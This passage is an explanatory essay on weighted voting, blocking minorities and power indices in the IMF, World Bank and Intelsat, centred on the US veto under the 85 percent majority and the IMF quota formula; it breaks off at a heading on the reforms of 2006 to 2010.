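# Weighted voting and blocking minorities in the IMF, the World Bank and Intelsat, and what they teach about shared AI projects

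## How weighted votes and blocking minorities work

Under weighted voting, the members of an organisation cast different numbers of votes, usually based on how much money they have paid in or how much they use a service. Most international organisations do not use it. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey from a research group, reports that after the Second World War about 45 percent of organisations used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. Development banks and commodity organisations are the main users of weighted voting. Powerful states are more willing to join when their votes reflect what they contribute, but weaker members are more likely to be outvoted. *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris, 1990) calls the system essential to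 the efficient operation of both institutions. The Forethought survey also considers weighted votes for an AI project shared by several states, on the tentative ground that its members would probably make large financial contributions.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the satellite organisation Intelsat all weighted their members' votes and required more than a simple majority for their most important decisions. Together, these rules let a large minority block a decision that most members support.

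### The three bodies

The IMF lends to countries in economic distress and advises governments on economic policy. It grew out of the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 and has 191 member countries. Each member contributes a sum called its quota, which also determines how much it may borrow. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus additional votes based on its quota. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, traces the basic votes to a worry at Bretton Woods that votes strictly proportional to money would make the Fund look like a business corporation. The original rule gave each member 250 basic votes plus one for every 100,000 dollars of quota. Quotas rose over the decades while the number of basic votes per member stayed at 250, so basic votes fell from over 14 percent of the total in 1956 to 2.1 percent in 1999. They have since risen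 to about 5 percent. A Board of Governors, mostly finance ministers and central bank heads, decides the most important matters, such as admitting members and revising quotas. An Executive Board runs the Fund from day to day. Large members have their own director on it, while smaller ones form groups that share a director, who must cast all the group's votes as one block.

The World Bank came out of the same conference and also has a worldwide membership. Its oldest arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends to middle-income countries for development projects. Another arm, the International Development Association (IDA), offers grants and interest-free loans to the poorest countries. Votes in the IBRD are based on each member's share of the capital, again on top of basic votes, while votes in the IDA are based on contributions to its fundraising rounds. The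 IBRD raises money by selling bonds on international capital markets (Kaya, 2015, *Power And Global Economic Institutions*), so a member's shareholding can be a poor guide to what it currently pays.

Intelsat ran a shared system of communications satellites. Governments created it under interim agreements in 1964, negotiated a permanent agreement by 1971, and much later privatised it. The United States could have built such a system alone, but according to Forethought, it gave up some control to get the public-relations benefits of an international organisation. Each country's votes belonged to its signatory, which was either the government or the telecommunications company that held the country's investment. The US signatory was a company called Comsat. Under the interim agreements, a signatory's votes matched its agreed percentage of the costs. Under the 1971 agreement, they depended on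 how much it used the satellites, so they changed with traffic, whereas an IMF quota changes only when the members vote to change it.

### The blocking rule

If a proposal needs at least *q* percent of all the votes, any group that holds more than 100 − *q* percent can block it, because the remaining members hold less than *q* percent. At a threshold of 85 percent, a blocking group needs more than 15 percent. Exactly 15 is too little, because the other 85 percent can pass the proposal on their own. Such a group is called a blocking minority, and a single member that can block a proposal has a veto. The United States holds 16.49 percent of the IMF's votes, so it has a veto over decisions that need 85 percent. No other member has one.

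The formula applies when the threshold is a share of all votes. If a rule counts only the votes cast, each absence among the other members makes blocking easier, because it raises the blockers' share of the votes cast.

A threshold high enough to give one member a veto also lets other members block decisions by voting together. With an 85 percent threshold, as many as six separate groups could each hold just over 15 percent of the votes, and any one of them could block a decision the other five supported. Leech notes that European Union countries, or developing countries, could block American proposals at the IMF if they voted as a bloc.

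### Why votes are not the same as power

A member's influence can be far out of proportion to its votes, as an example in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie 2011) shows. Three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The member with 50 votes can pass a proposal with the help of either of the others, but those two together have only 50 votes and can't pass anything without it. The member with 49 votes therefore has no more influence than the member with one.

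The Banzhaf index measures this. A member is decisive in a combination of members if the combination has enough votes to win but would lose without that member. The index for member *i* is η<sub>i</sub> / Ση<sub>j</sub>, where η<sub>i</sub> is the number of combinations in which *i* is decisive and Ση<sub>j</sub> is the sum of these numbers for all members.

At a threshold of 51, there are three winning combinations: 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three members. The member with 50 votes is decisive in all of them, while the other two are each decisive only when paired with that member alone. Members are therefore decisive five times in total, and their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. At a threshold of 85, the only winning combinations are 50 with 49 and all three members. Both large members are decisive in each, so they have half the power each and the smallest member has none.

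This happened in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community before 1973. Luxembourg had one vote, but Leech notes that it could never affect the outcome because of how many votes the other countries had.

The main rival to Banzhaf's measure is the Shapley-Shubik index. If members join a proposal one at a time, a member's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which its votes bring the total up to the threshold. With 50, 49 and 1 votes and a threshold of 51, the member with 50 does this in four of the six orders and the others in one each, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The two indices rest on different ideas of power. The Shapley-Shubik index comes from the theory of bargaining over a fixed prize that the winners divide, while Banzhaf's counts how often a member can change the outcome, which the voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover call "I-power", for influence.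 Influence seems the better notion for a decision that binds all members alike, such as a change to the rules, while a vote that hands out posts or contracts is closer to dividing a prize.

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, computed Banzhaf indices for all 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. At 50 percent, the United States has 23.26 percent of the power, well above its share of the votes, while the other large members have a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. Japan, for example, has 6.14 percent of the votes and 5.54 percent of the power. Power matches votes most closely at a threshold of 58 or 60 percent, depending on how the match is measured. At 85 percent, the American index falls to 2.91 percent, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's.

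That last result looks absurd, since at 85 percent the United States has a veto and the other three do not. The index measures each member's share of everyone's influence at a given threshold, and a high threshold makes many members decisive at once. It doesn't measure how much influence there is in total. It also combines the power to block decisions with the power to pass them.

### What a higher threshold gives and what it costs

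In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) started from the same list of combinations but proposed separate measures for a member's power to prevent action, its power to initiate action, and the power of the whole body to act. *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* (Leech 2002) sets out the definitions. With *n* members, there are 2<sup>n</sup> ways for them to divide into supporters and opponents of a proposal, and the proposal passes in *w* of these divisions.

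- The body's power to act is *w* / 2<sup>n</sup>, the share of all divisions that end in a decision.
- A member's power to prevent action is η<sub>i</sub> / *w*, the share of winning combinations that it could break by leaving.
- A member's power to initiate action is η<sub>i</sub> / (2<sup>n</sup> − *w*), the share of losing combinations that it could rescue by joining.

At a simple majority, a member's power to prevent action normally equals its power to initiate action, but the two diverge as the threshold rises, as the example with three members shows. Where a cell has three figures, they are for the members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, in that order.

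| Threshold | Banzhaf shares | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Body's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/8 |
| 85 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 1/8 |

At a threshold of 51, the largest member already has a veto, because blocking takes more than 49 votes and it has 50. Raising the threshold to 85 gives it no further protection and cuts its power to initiate action from 3/5 to 1/3. The change benefits the member with 49 votes, which gains a veto. Under unanimity, all three members have equal power, and a proposal passes in only one of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes.

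As the threshold rises, the power to act falls much faster in an organisation with many members. At the IMF, about half of all possible combinations of members could pass a proposal at a threshold of 50 percent. Petróczy calculates that this share falls to 26.16 percent at a threshold of 58 percent and 20.48 percent at 60 percent. The number of members matters too. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's own rules had nearly immobilised it from the outset, and that it had even less power to act after it enlarged.

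John Maynard Keynes made much the same point before anyone had a formula for it. During the planning of the IMF in 1943, the Americans, who were to have about 33 percent of the votes, proposed a four-fifths majority for major decisions. Keynes, who led the British side, preferred simple majorities throughout. He warned that the American rule would hinder the United States in making changes it wanted as much as it would help it block changes it disliked. Leech agrees that the Fund should decide everything by simple majority, and argues that the United States should support this if it wants more influence. This advice follows from the numbers only if a member cares about getting things done roughly as much as about avoiding harm, and a country that supplies a third of the money may care more about avoiding harm. The Americans did not trust the new institutions, and a founder in that position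 may accept being less able to initiate changes if it can never be outvoted on the things that matter most.

All these measures call for some caution, because they treat every combination of members as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin, while real governments have allies and settled interests. IMF directors also seldom vote, because they prefer to talk until they agree. Leech answers that the indices describe what the rules allow, not how members behave, and that the directors know the voting strengths and bargain accordingly. This is a fair defence of using the indices to design voting rules.

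The coin-tossing assumption hides how much stronger the United States' veto is than Brazil's ability to block. At the 85 percent threshold, Brazil has 2.22 percent of the votes and a Banzhaf share of 2.59 percent, against 2.91 percent for the United States. These shares are proportional to each member's power to prevent action, which is the fraction of winning combinations that would fail without it. The United States could break every winning combination, so Brazil could break about 89 percent of them (2.59 divided by 2.91). Brazil's figure is this high because combinations that reach 85 percent by chance nearly always do so with hardly a vote to spare. In practice, Brazil can block a proposal only when enough other members also oppose it, whereas the United States can always block alone. That certainty is most of what a veto is worth to a government deciding whether to hand over money or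 technology.

### Bargaining when power is shifting

Founders fix voting weights and thresholds at the start, but members later grow stronger or weaker. This creates what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to honour it later.

The idea comes from the study of war. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked in 1995 why two states would ever fight if they agree about their relative strength and know that war is costly to both. In his model one state would win a war today with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, and from the next period onwards with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. In each period it demands a share of whatever is in dispute, and the other state gives in or fights. Once the rising state has grown, it will demand as much as the other can bear. It may sincerely wish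 to promise moderation, but no third party exists to hold it to the promise. The best it can offer its declining neighbour is therefore everything today and poor terms for ever after. If the neighbour would do better by fighting now, it fights. With δ for the weight that both place on the next period and *c* for the declining state's cost of war, this happens when

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>.

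Neither state is mistaken about the other. The declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because the prospect of bad terms in peacetime is reason enough. German fears of Russian growth before 1914 fit the model well, but Fearon thinks they probably made war more likely only in combination with other causes.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, stated the condition more generally: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the parties gain by agreeing. Suppose a venture is worth 100 to its two members, almost all of it in later years. If it broke up today, the declining member could secure 60 and the rising member 30, so agreement is worth an extra 10. Both would prefer a split of 65 to 35 to breaking up. But the rising member will soon be able to secure 50 on its own, and will then insist on at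 least that much. The declining member would then get at most 50, so it leaves now and takes 60. The venture fails because the shift of 20 exceeds the surplus of 10.

This arithmetic also applies where no armies are involved. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and democratic transitions, and between rival factions within a state. In an international organisation, the counterpart of going to war is refusing to join, withholding a contribution or setting up a rival organisation.

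A founder that holds 40 percent of the votes, pays most of the early costs and expects to fall to 20 percent wants protection against the majorities it may face in twenty years. Today's smaller members cannot give it that protection by promising to behave. A charter can partly stand in for the missing third party. If changing the weights requires 85 percent of the votes, the founder can block any change on its own as long as it keeps more than 15 percent, so it does not have to trust the other members. This veto is unusual because it is as strong at 20 percent of the votes as at 40.

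A member that expects to grow from 5 percent to 25 wants weights that follow its growth instead. If the founder has a veto over reweighting, the member with the most to lose from the change can block it. The founder may promise to approve fairer weights when the time comes, but the commitment problem is now the founder's. Once the rising member has paid in and come to depend on the organisation, the founder has a strong reason to delay.

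Members bargain over votes, and the votes they win strengthen them in the next bargain. Powell discusses the equivalent problem in territorial disputes. States can usually settle through a series of small concessions if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. They may fail if a small concession shifts it sharply, as when a mountain pass decides who could win the next war. Voting power shifts this sharply at the blocking line. A member that falls from 30 percent of the votes to 29 loses very little, but one that falls from 15.1 percent to 14.9 loses its veto. Powell adds that such a jump prevents a deal only if it is fairly large relative to what a breakdown would destroy. One would therefore expect a member just above the line to resist small losses of votes most stubbornly where it can block decisions without putting the whole organisation at risk.

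Some scholars of the IMF and the World Bank expect leading states to give rising ones more formal power because institutions that fail to keep up become irrelevant. Others expect it because leading states show restraint to keep other states participating. Kaya observes that neither view explains the long lag between changes in economic weight and changes in votes. A rule that lets the states likely to lose from a change refuse it is at least part of a plausible explanation, though Kaya herself looks to wider differences between institutions, including how members fund them and what the dominant states think they are for.

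The rising member can threaten to leave or to put its money elsewhere, and the better that alternative is, the more a veto holder risks by refusing to give it more votes. It can also accept fewer votes than its growth would justify. Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for a similar reason, to make a preventive attack less attractive. The founders can also write a rule that recalculates the weights from a measure such as use, as Intelsat's 1971 rule did, so that ordinary shifts in shares never need a vote that a declining member could block.

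## The IMF's 85 percent majority and the US veto

The United States has been able to block the IMF's most important decisions since the Fund began. Its veto now rests on the requirement that these decisions receive 85 percent of the votes. Governments wrote that requirement into the Fund's charter, the Articles of Agreement, in 1969, originally to give a group of European countries a veto of their own. The United States came to need it only in the 1970s, when its share of the votes was about to fall below 20 percent.

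### From four-fifths to 85 percent

At Bretton Woods, the Americans prevailed over Keynes, and the Articles required special majorities for a few decisions. These needed a larger share of all the votes, such as 75 or 80 percent, while most decisions took a simple majority of the votes cast, according to Gold, the Fund's General Counsel, in *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (1969). An amendment to the Articles needed the agreement of three-fifths of the members, holding four-fifths of the votes. Blocking one therefore took more than 20 percent of the votes, and the United States had about a third in the wartime plans.

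By the late 1960s, the US share of the votes had fallen to about 22 percent, and the six countries of the European Common Market together had about 16 percent. The members were then negotiating the First Amendment to the Articles, which created a new reserve asset called the special drawing right (SDR). Governments hold reserves of gold and foreign currency to support their own currencies. For years, much of the growth in the world's reserves had come from American deficits, which supplied dollars to other countries, but some of those countries no longer wanted more. Under the amendment, the Fund could allocate SDRs to members in proportion to their quotas, and a member short of reserves could exchange them for another member's currency. SDRs are backed only by members' obligation to accept them, not by gold or currency, so the Fund creates new reserves whenever it allocates them.

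The Common Market countries wanted as much influence over that decision as the United States had. Their 16 percent of the votes was just enough to block an allocation at a threshold of 85 percent, but not at 80 percent. Gold reports that the members agreed on 85 percent as part of a much broader compromise. He adds that if the dispute had dragged on, they might have found it easier to reach agreement in a new organisation than within the Fund. Under the amendment, which took effect on July 28, 1969, the United States could still block any allocation, but the Europeans could also block one if they voted together. The members intended this result, which Keynes had warned the Americans about in 1943 as a side effect.

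The next change served the United States. In the mid-1970s, the members negotiated a revision of quotas and a Second Amendment at the same time. They agreed to double the share of the major oil exporters without reducing the collective share of other developing countries, so the industrial countries had to give up votes. According to *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (Gold, 1976), the oil exporters' share of the votes rose from 5.49 to 9.90 percent, while the industrial countries' share fell from 57.74 to 55.09 percent. The American share fell from 20.75 to 19.96 percent.

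The cut from 20.75 to 19.96 percent of the votes took the United States below the 20 percent line for blocking an 80 percent majority. It accepted the cut on the understanding that the 80 percent majorities in the Articles, including the one for amendments, would rise to 85 percent, which would lower the blocking line to 15 percent. Under the old share and line, the United States would have lost its veto once total votes grew by 3.75 percent with none going to it. Under the new ones, total votes could grow by 33 percent before that happened.

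Raising the required majority to 85 percent also helped any other group of members that could gather more than 15 percent of the votes. The Second Amendment, which took effect in April 1978, gave such groups more decisions to block. It reduced the Fund's special majorities to two, 70 and 85 percent, with one exception, but required them for many more decisions than before. Gold explains that the 70 percent majority was mostly for operational decisions that were more than routine. He sees no single explanation for all the decisions that need 85 percent.

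### Which decisions need which majority

The table below lists the main decisions that require each majority. Most entries come from the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016), and the entry on the number of Executive Directors comes from its *Amendment of the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (2016). Loans and most policy decisions need only a simple majority, according to *The International Monetary Fund*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

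| Majority | Main decisions | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent of all votes | Changing quotas; amending the Articles (three-fifths of members must also agree); allocating SDRs; selling gold; changing the principle for valuing the SDR; changing the number of Executive Directors; expelling a member | More than 15 percent |
| 70 percent of all votes | Setting the Fund's interest charges and the SDR interest rate; choosing how members pay for quota increases; postponing a member's repayment; suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30 percent |
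| Simple majority of votes cast | Loans and most policy decisions | Half the votes cast |

Special majorities are shares of all members' votes, including those not cast, so abstaining or failing to act has the same effect as voting no. This matters for the United States because its government often can't act without Congress.

The Articles contain two stronger protections. The Fund can't change a member's quota without that member's consent, so no majority can make a country pay in more. Three provisions of the Articles can be amended only if every member agrees.

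### Who can block today

The United States has 831,401 votes, according to the IMF. All but 1,459 of these come from its quota of 82,994.2 million SDRs, at one vote for every 100,000 SDRs. The IMF still listed that quota unchanged in the second half of 2026. The largest members have the following shares. The European figures come from the IMF's (2010) calculations for the reform that now governs quotas.

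| Member | Percent of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 16.49 |
| Japan | 6.14 |
| China | 6.08 |
| Germany | 5.31 |
| France | 4.02 |
| United Kingdom | 4.02 |
| Italy | 3.02 |

Without the United States, it takes at least three members to block an 85 percent decision, since even Japan and China together have only 12.22 percent of the votes. Japan and China could block one with Germany, France, Britain or Italy, although with Italy they would have only 15.24 percent. The four European countries together have 16.37 percent, which is enough to block a decision without Japan or China. Germany, France and Italy have only 12.35 percent, so since Britain left the European Union, a bloc of EU members has also needed some of the smaller member states. The United States needs partners too when a decision requires a 70 percent majority, such as a change in the Fund's interest charges. It could block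 such a change with Japan, Germany and either France or Britain, but not with Japan and Germany alone.

The American veto has a margin of about one and a half percentage points. Suppose total votes grow by a fraction *g*, and the United States receives a fraction *f* of the new votes. It keeps its veto as long as

(0.1649 + *fg*) / (1 + *g*) > 0.15.

If the United States receives none of the new votes (*f* = 0), it keeps its veto only while *g*, the growth in total votes, is below 0.1649/0.15 − 1, or about 9.9 percent. That is roughly 500,000 votes, or 50 billion SDRs of quota. If it received a tenth of the new votes, the total could grow by nearly 30 percent before it lost the veto. If it received 15 percent or more, it would keep the veto however much the total grew.

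If China alone received all 500,000 votes in this margin, its share would more than double, from about 6 percent to about 14.6 percent, and the United States would still barely keep its veto. Every other member's share would shrink by about a tenth, with Japan's falling from 6.14 to about 5.6 percent. The US veto by itself therefore does not explain why China has so few votes, because other members would also have to accept smaller shares.

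A single general increase in quotas could take the US share of the votes below the 15 percent needed for a veto. If every other member raised its quota by half and the United States did not, the US share would fall below 12 percent. The other members can't force this, because a change in quotas itself needs 85 percent of the votes. The United States therefore keeps its veto unless it agrees to quotas that take its share below 15 percent.

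### Decisions without formal votes

The Executive Board has 25 directors and usually meets several times a week, but it hardly ever votes formally. Instead, under the Fund's Rule C-10, the chairman ordinarily judges "the sense of the meeting". Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, cite a definition of this phrase as a position whose supporters would have enough votes to carry it if the Board voted. The chairman therefore has to keep the weighted votes in mind while listening to the debate. A consensus can leave some directors unhappy, as long as they lack the votes to change the result.

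Leech reports that directors avoid formal votes to prevent confrontation. There is also a practical reason. The Fund relies on governments to supply its money and carry out its policies, and a government that has just lost a public vote may be less willing to do either.

Weighted votes can settle a matter without a formal vote. In April 2026, the IMF welcomed Venezuela back after members with a majority of the voting power had established relations with its government. The Fund judged its members' position by adding up the votes of the countries that had already taken a side.

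Consensus on decisions that need 85 percent has to include the United States. If it opposes a plan for new quotas, the plan can't pass, so the Fund's management has little reason to propose it. The other members will usually try to find out what the US Treasury would accept before they settle the details. The veto can therefore be very powerful even if it is rarely used, and a count of American "no" votes would miss most of its effect. The full effect is hard to measure because there are few records of proposals that were never made.

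A high voting threshold can block a reform that the Articles authorize. Since the Second Amendment, they have allowed members to create a Council of ministers that could take decisions itself, unlike the existing ministerial committee, which only gives advice. Creating the Council requires 85 percent of the votes. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office notes that members have never created it, despite several rounds of debate. The threshold is probably not the only obstacle, because some important questions about the Council remain unsettled.

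### American influence over loans

Loans need only a simple majority, so the United States has no veto over them. It would need allies with about another third of the votes to block one. Researchers have still found that the Fund treats countries friendly to the United States better. Malis and colleagues summarize much of this work as background to a mathematical model.

Axel Dreher and several co-authors found that developing countries receive larger IMF loans while they hold temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council. A seat lasts two years and gives a government a vote that powerful countries may want, even if the country's economy is no different from the year before. The researchers could therefore look for favours without simply comparing America's friends with its enemies, which differ in many other ways. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland also report that Zimbabwe reversed its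 position in the Security Council in 1992 after facing the threat of new IMF loan conditions for voting against an American-backed resolution on Iraq.

Other studies looked at loan conditions, the policy changes a borrower must make to receive the money. Dreher and Jensen found that countries politically important to the United States get IMF loans with fewer and less stringent conditions, and Randall Stone separately found the same. Broz and Hawes found evidence that the Fund is also sensitive to the interests of large American banks. Lipscy and Lee found that allies of the United States and other powerful states hold smaller currency reserves and have more frequent currency and banking crises, as one might expect if their governments counted on a lenient rescue.

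Copelovitch and Powers challenged this view in 2021. The Security Council results also have more than one possible explanation, because Britain and France have permanent seats on the Council and large voting shares at the Fund, so they too may want to reward temporary members. The evidence that politics affects lending is stronger than the evidence separating American influence from that of other rich countries.

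Stone explains the pattern with two sets of rules. The formal rules produce decisions by consensus, while informal ones give powerful countries exceptional access when something important to them is at stake. Weaker countries accept this in exchange for a larger share of formal power than their resources would justify. In Stone's model, the leading state can veto a decision after the institution has made it. Malis and colleagues think this fits everyday lending less well than it fits decisions that need an 85 percent majority.

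Their own model concerns everyday decisions, with World Bank projects as the main example. An organisation's staff propose projects to the leading state and the other members, and want as many approved as possible. The other members care about a project's benefits for development but can't observe them directly, so they rely on the staff's judgement. If the staff have little expertise, the other members have less reason to trust a recommendation, and the staff need the leading state's support as well. They then propose some projects of low developmental value because these serve that state's political interests, even if it never asks them to. As the staff become more expert, the other members follow their advice more readily, and the leading state's votes lose some of their value.

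None of these explanations of American influence over lending depends on the 85 percent majority rule. If the members abolished the veto, the United States would still have by far the largest vote on the Board and close ties to most of the other big contributors. A veto over quotas may help it get its way on loans, since the staff and other members will want its goodwill when the Fund next needs more money. But the findings on lending are weak evidence about the veto's effects.

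### The case for the veto and the case against it

Supporters of the veto can point to the role of the US Congress. American law requires congressional approval for any change to the Articles, so Congress in effect has its own veto over amendments, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* notes. Legislators who can block amendments have less reason to fear that the institution they fund will act against their interests.

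The veto has also made it easier for the United States to give up votes. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the US share, which is low relative to the size of the US economy, as a choice. The United States let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its own financial commitment, while protecting its veto over major decisions. If only its share of the votes had protected it, it would probably have resisted each loss more strongly. The clearest example is the bargain of 1976, in which it gave up votes in return for a higher threshold.

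The model by Malis and colleagues offers some support for a weaker claim. The other members benefit from giving the leading state a fairly large share of the votes, because the staff are reluctant to recommend projects when that state has too little influence. If its share is too large, the staff have little reason to serve the other members' interest in development. A separate result is that the leading state may leave if the staff become so expert that they no longer need its support. Withdrawal is a real possibility, since the United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council, none of which gives it extra votes. But the model is about a large vote on ordinary projects, which a country could have without a veto over the rules.

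The consent rule weakens the case further. No majority can raise the American quota without American consent, so the United States does not need a veto to protect its taxpayers from larger subscriptions. The veto adds protection against losing influence to other members and against changes in how the Fund uses the money it already has. A large contributor may reasonably want both protections, but they are harder to justify to the other members than a right to refuse to pay.

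The main practical objection is delay. Montanino's *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important* (2015) explains that the United States alone held up the 2010 quota reform until Congress ratified it in December 2015. A further increase of 50 percent, which the members approved in 2023, was still waiting for Congress in April 2026, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The rule that keeps Congress committed also lets it hold up every other member through lack of interest. It can stop a change by not voting on it, even if the American government negotiated the change and wants it to go through.

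Leech makes a different objection, based on the votes of 1999, when the United States had just over 17 percent. He found that its power over ordinary decisions was considerably greater than this share. When decisions required 85 percent, it could do little more than block them, and the Fund's own power to act was severely limited. Besides replacing special majorities with simple ones, Leech would adjust the votes repeatedly until each member's power, as measured by the indices, matched a chosen target such as its share of quotas. Since the United States' share of power exceeds its share of votes under a simple majority, matching its power to its quota would mean giving it fewer votes. It would lose both its veto and some of its weight in ordinary decisions. Congress seems unlikely to agree to this, even if the indices suggest that the United States would be better able to get things done.

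Some critics think the veto gets too much attention. Common Dreams (2009), a progressive news site, argued that the rich countries' joint majority matters more, because Europe and the other high-income countries had almost always voted with the United States. On this view, deciding everything by simple majority would change little for poor countries, which would still lose whenever the rich ones agreed. The argument is strong for loans and everyday policy, which a simple majority already decides, but weaker for quotas and amendments, where the United States can block a change that the other rich countries support, as it did after 2010.

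The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007), from a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, proposed a double majority. Every decision would need a majority of the member countries, with one vote each, as well as a majority of the weighted votes. The group argued that new quota calculations could reduce developing countries' influence even if basic votes rose. The Fund already uses a double test for amendments, which need three-fifths of the members as well as 85 percent of the votes. Requiring a double majority for all decisions would let many small countries together block a loan policy or a budget that the rich countries wanted. But because the proposal only adds a requirement, it would give small countries more power to prevent decisions than to initiate them. The American veto would survive unless the members also lowered the 85 percent threshold, which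 would require an amendment that the United States could block.

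## IMF quotas as China's economy grew

China's share of world output at market exchange rates rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. China has about 6 percent of the IMF's votes, slightly fewer than Japan. In 2008 the members agreed on a formula for calculating quota shares, which would more than double China's share. The members have agreed on several changes to quotas since 2006. China gained from the early ones, but none has come close to closing the gap, and the most recent increase, approved in 2023, would leave every member's share unchanged.

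### The 2008 quota formula

The Articles require a review of quotas at least every five years, but they don't set out how to divide them. The members have used formulas since the beginning, without letting a formula settle the matter. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, a report published by Boston University, describe how the founders in 1944 worked backwards, choosing variables and weights that produced the shares the major powers had already agreed on. The 2008 formula was the first new one in more than 25 years. It gives each member a calculated quota share (CQS):

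CQS = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × Openness + 0.15 × Variability + 0.05 × Reserves)<sup>k</sup>, with *k* = 0.95.

Each variable is the member's share of the total for all members. The results are then rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

- **GDP** is a three-year average of the size of the economy. Market exchange rates count for 60 percent of it and purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, for 40 percent.
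- **Openness** is a five-year average of everything a country receives from and pays to the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers. It leaves out purchases and sales of financial assets.
- **Variability** measures how far a country's current receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend over 13 years. It stands in for the risk that the country will need to borrow from the Fund.
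- **Reserves** are the country's official holdings of foreign currency, gold and claims on the IMF, averaged over 12 months.
- **The compression factor**, *k*, narrows the differences between large and small members. A member ten times as large as another on the four variables gets a share only 8.9 times as large, and one a thousand times as large gets about 708 times as much.

Which countries gain depends heavily on the choice of variables. In the Boston study, 142 of the 190 members have larger economies at PPP than at market rates, and most of these are poorer countries. They would do better if PPP counted for more. Openness favours countries in the middle of supply chains, because a component that is imported, built into a machine and exported again is counted both when it enters and when it leaves. Singapore, Switzerland, Ireland and Luxembourg are among the countries with the most to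 gain from the present formula, though people who call the Fund unrepresentative usually have other countries in mind.

The formula disadvantages the United States for the opposite reason. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, estimates the U.S. share of the world economy at 24.4 percent at market rates and 21 percent on the formula's blended measure of GDP. GDP makes up half the formula, so it contributes about 10.5 percentage points to the U.S. share before compression. The other half adds far less because the United States trades little for its size and holds modest reserves.

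### What the formula would do to the US veto

Colodenco and colleagues compared actual quota shares with the formula's results, using IMF data through 2022. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the shares that would result if members raised total quotas by 50 percent and divided the whole increase according to the formula.

| Percent of quotas | Actual | Formula | After a 50 percent increase divided by the formula |
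|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 | 16.55 |
| China | 6.40 | 14.61 | 9.14 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 | 5.76 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.48 | 22.07 | 25.01 |
| Other advanced economies | 11.19 | 12.41 | 11.60 |
| Emerging and developing countries except China | 32.04 | 31.79 | 31.96 |

Applying the formula in full would end the US veto. Basic votes make up 5.502 percent of all votes, and quotas determine the other 94.498 percent. The formula would give the United States 14.78 percent of quotas and therefore 13.97 percent of the votes. Its basic votes would raise that to 13.99 percent, still below the 15 percent needed for a veto. China would have 13.84 percent, almost as much as the United States but also too little for a veto. To keep its veto, the United States needs a little over 15.8 percent of quotas. The IMF (2025) has since added data for 2023, but one more year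 is unlikely to change these results much because the formula averages GDP over three years and the other large variables over longer periods.

Nobody has to apply the formula in full, however. Members normally use it to divide new quotas, and each keeps the quota it already has. If a member's actual share is *a*, its formula share is *f* and total quotas grow by a fraction *g*, all of it divided by the formula, its new share is

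(*a* + *gf*) / (1 + *g*).

With a 50 percent increase, the United States would keep 16.55 percent of quotas and about 15.7 percent of the votes. It would keep its veto until total quotas had grown by about 150 percent. Each increase divides the gap between a member's actual share and its formula share by 1 + *g*, where *g* is the proportional increase in total quotas. China's gap of 8.21 percentage points would therefore fall to about 5.5 after one 50 percent increase and to about 2.4 after three. With one review every five years, the change would be slow enough for a declining member to anticipate each step.

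In practice, members have moved even more slowly. They can divide a quota increase by giving every member the same percentage, which leaves shares unchanged, by using the formula, or by making ad hoc increases for particular countries. On average, equal percentages have made up about 70 percent of past increases. If members divided 70 percent of a 50 percent increase this way and the rest by the formula, China's share would rise only from 6.4 to about 7.2 percent.

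The formula would end the US veto, but a smaller realignment that still mattered to China could leave the veto in place for years. The larger difficulty is that China's gain would come partly from much poorer countries. China would gain 8.21 points, far more than the next largest gain, India's 0.89. Latin America and the Caribbean would lose 1.46 points and sub-Saharan Africa 0.80. The poorest quarter of members would lose 0.59 points as a group. Emerging and developing countries other than China would together lose a quarter of a point. Of the 153 emerging and developing countries, including China, 41 would gain share, 53 would lose it and 59 would see almost no change.

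### The reforms of 2006, 2008 and 2010

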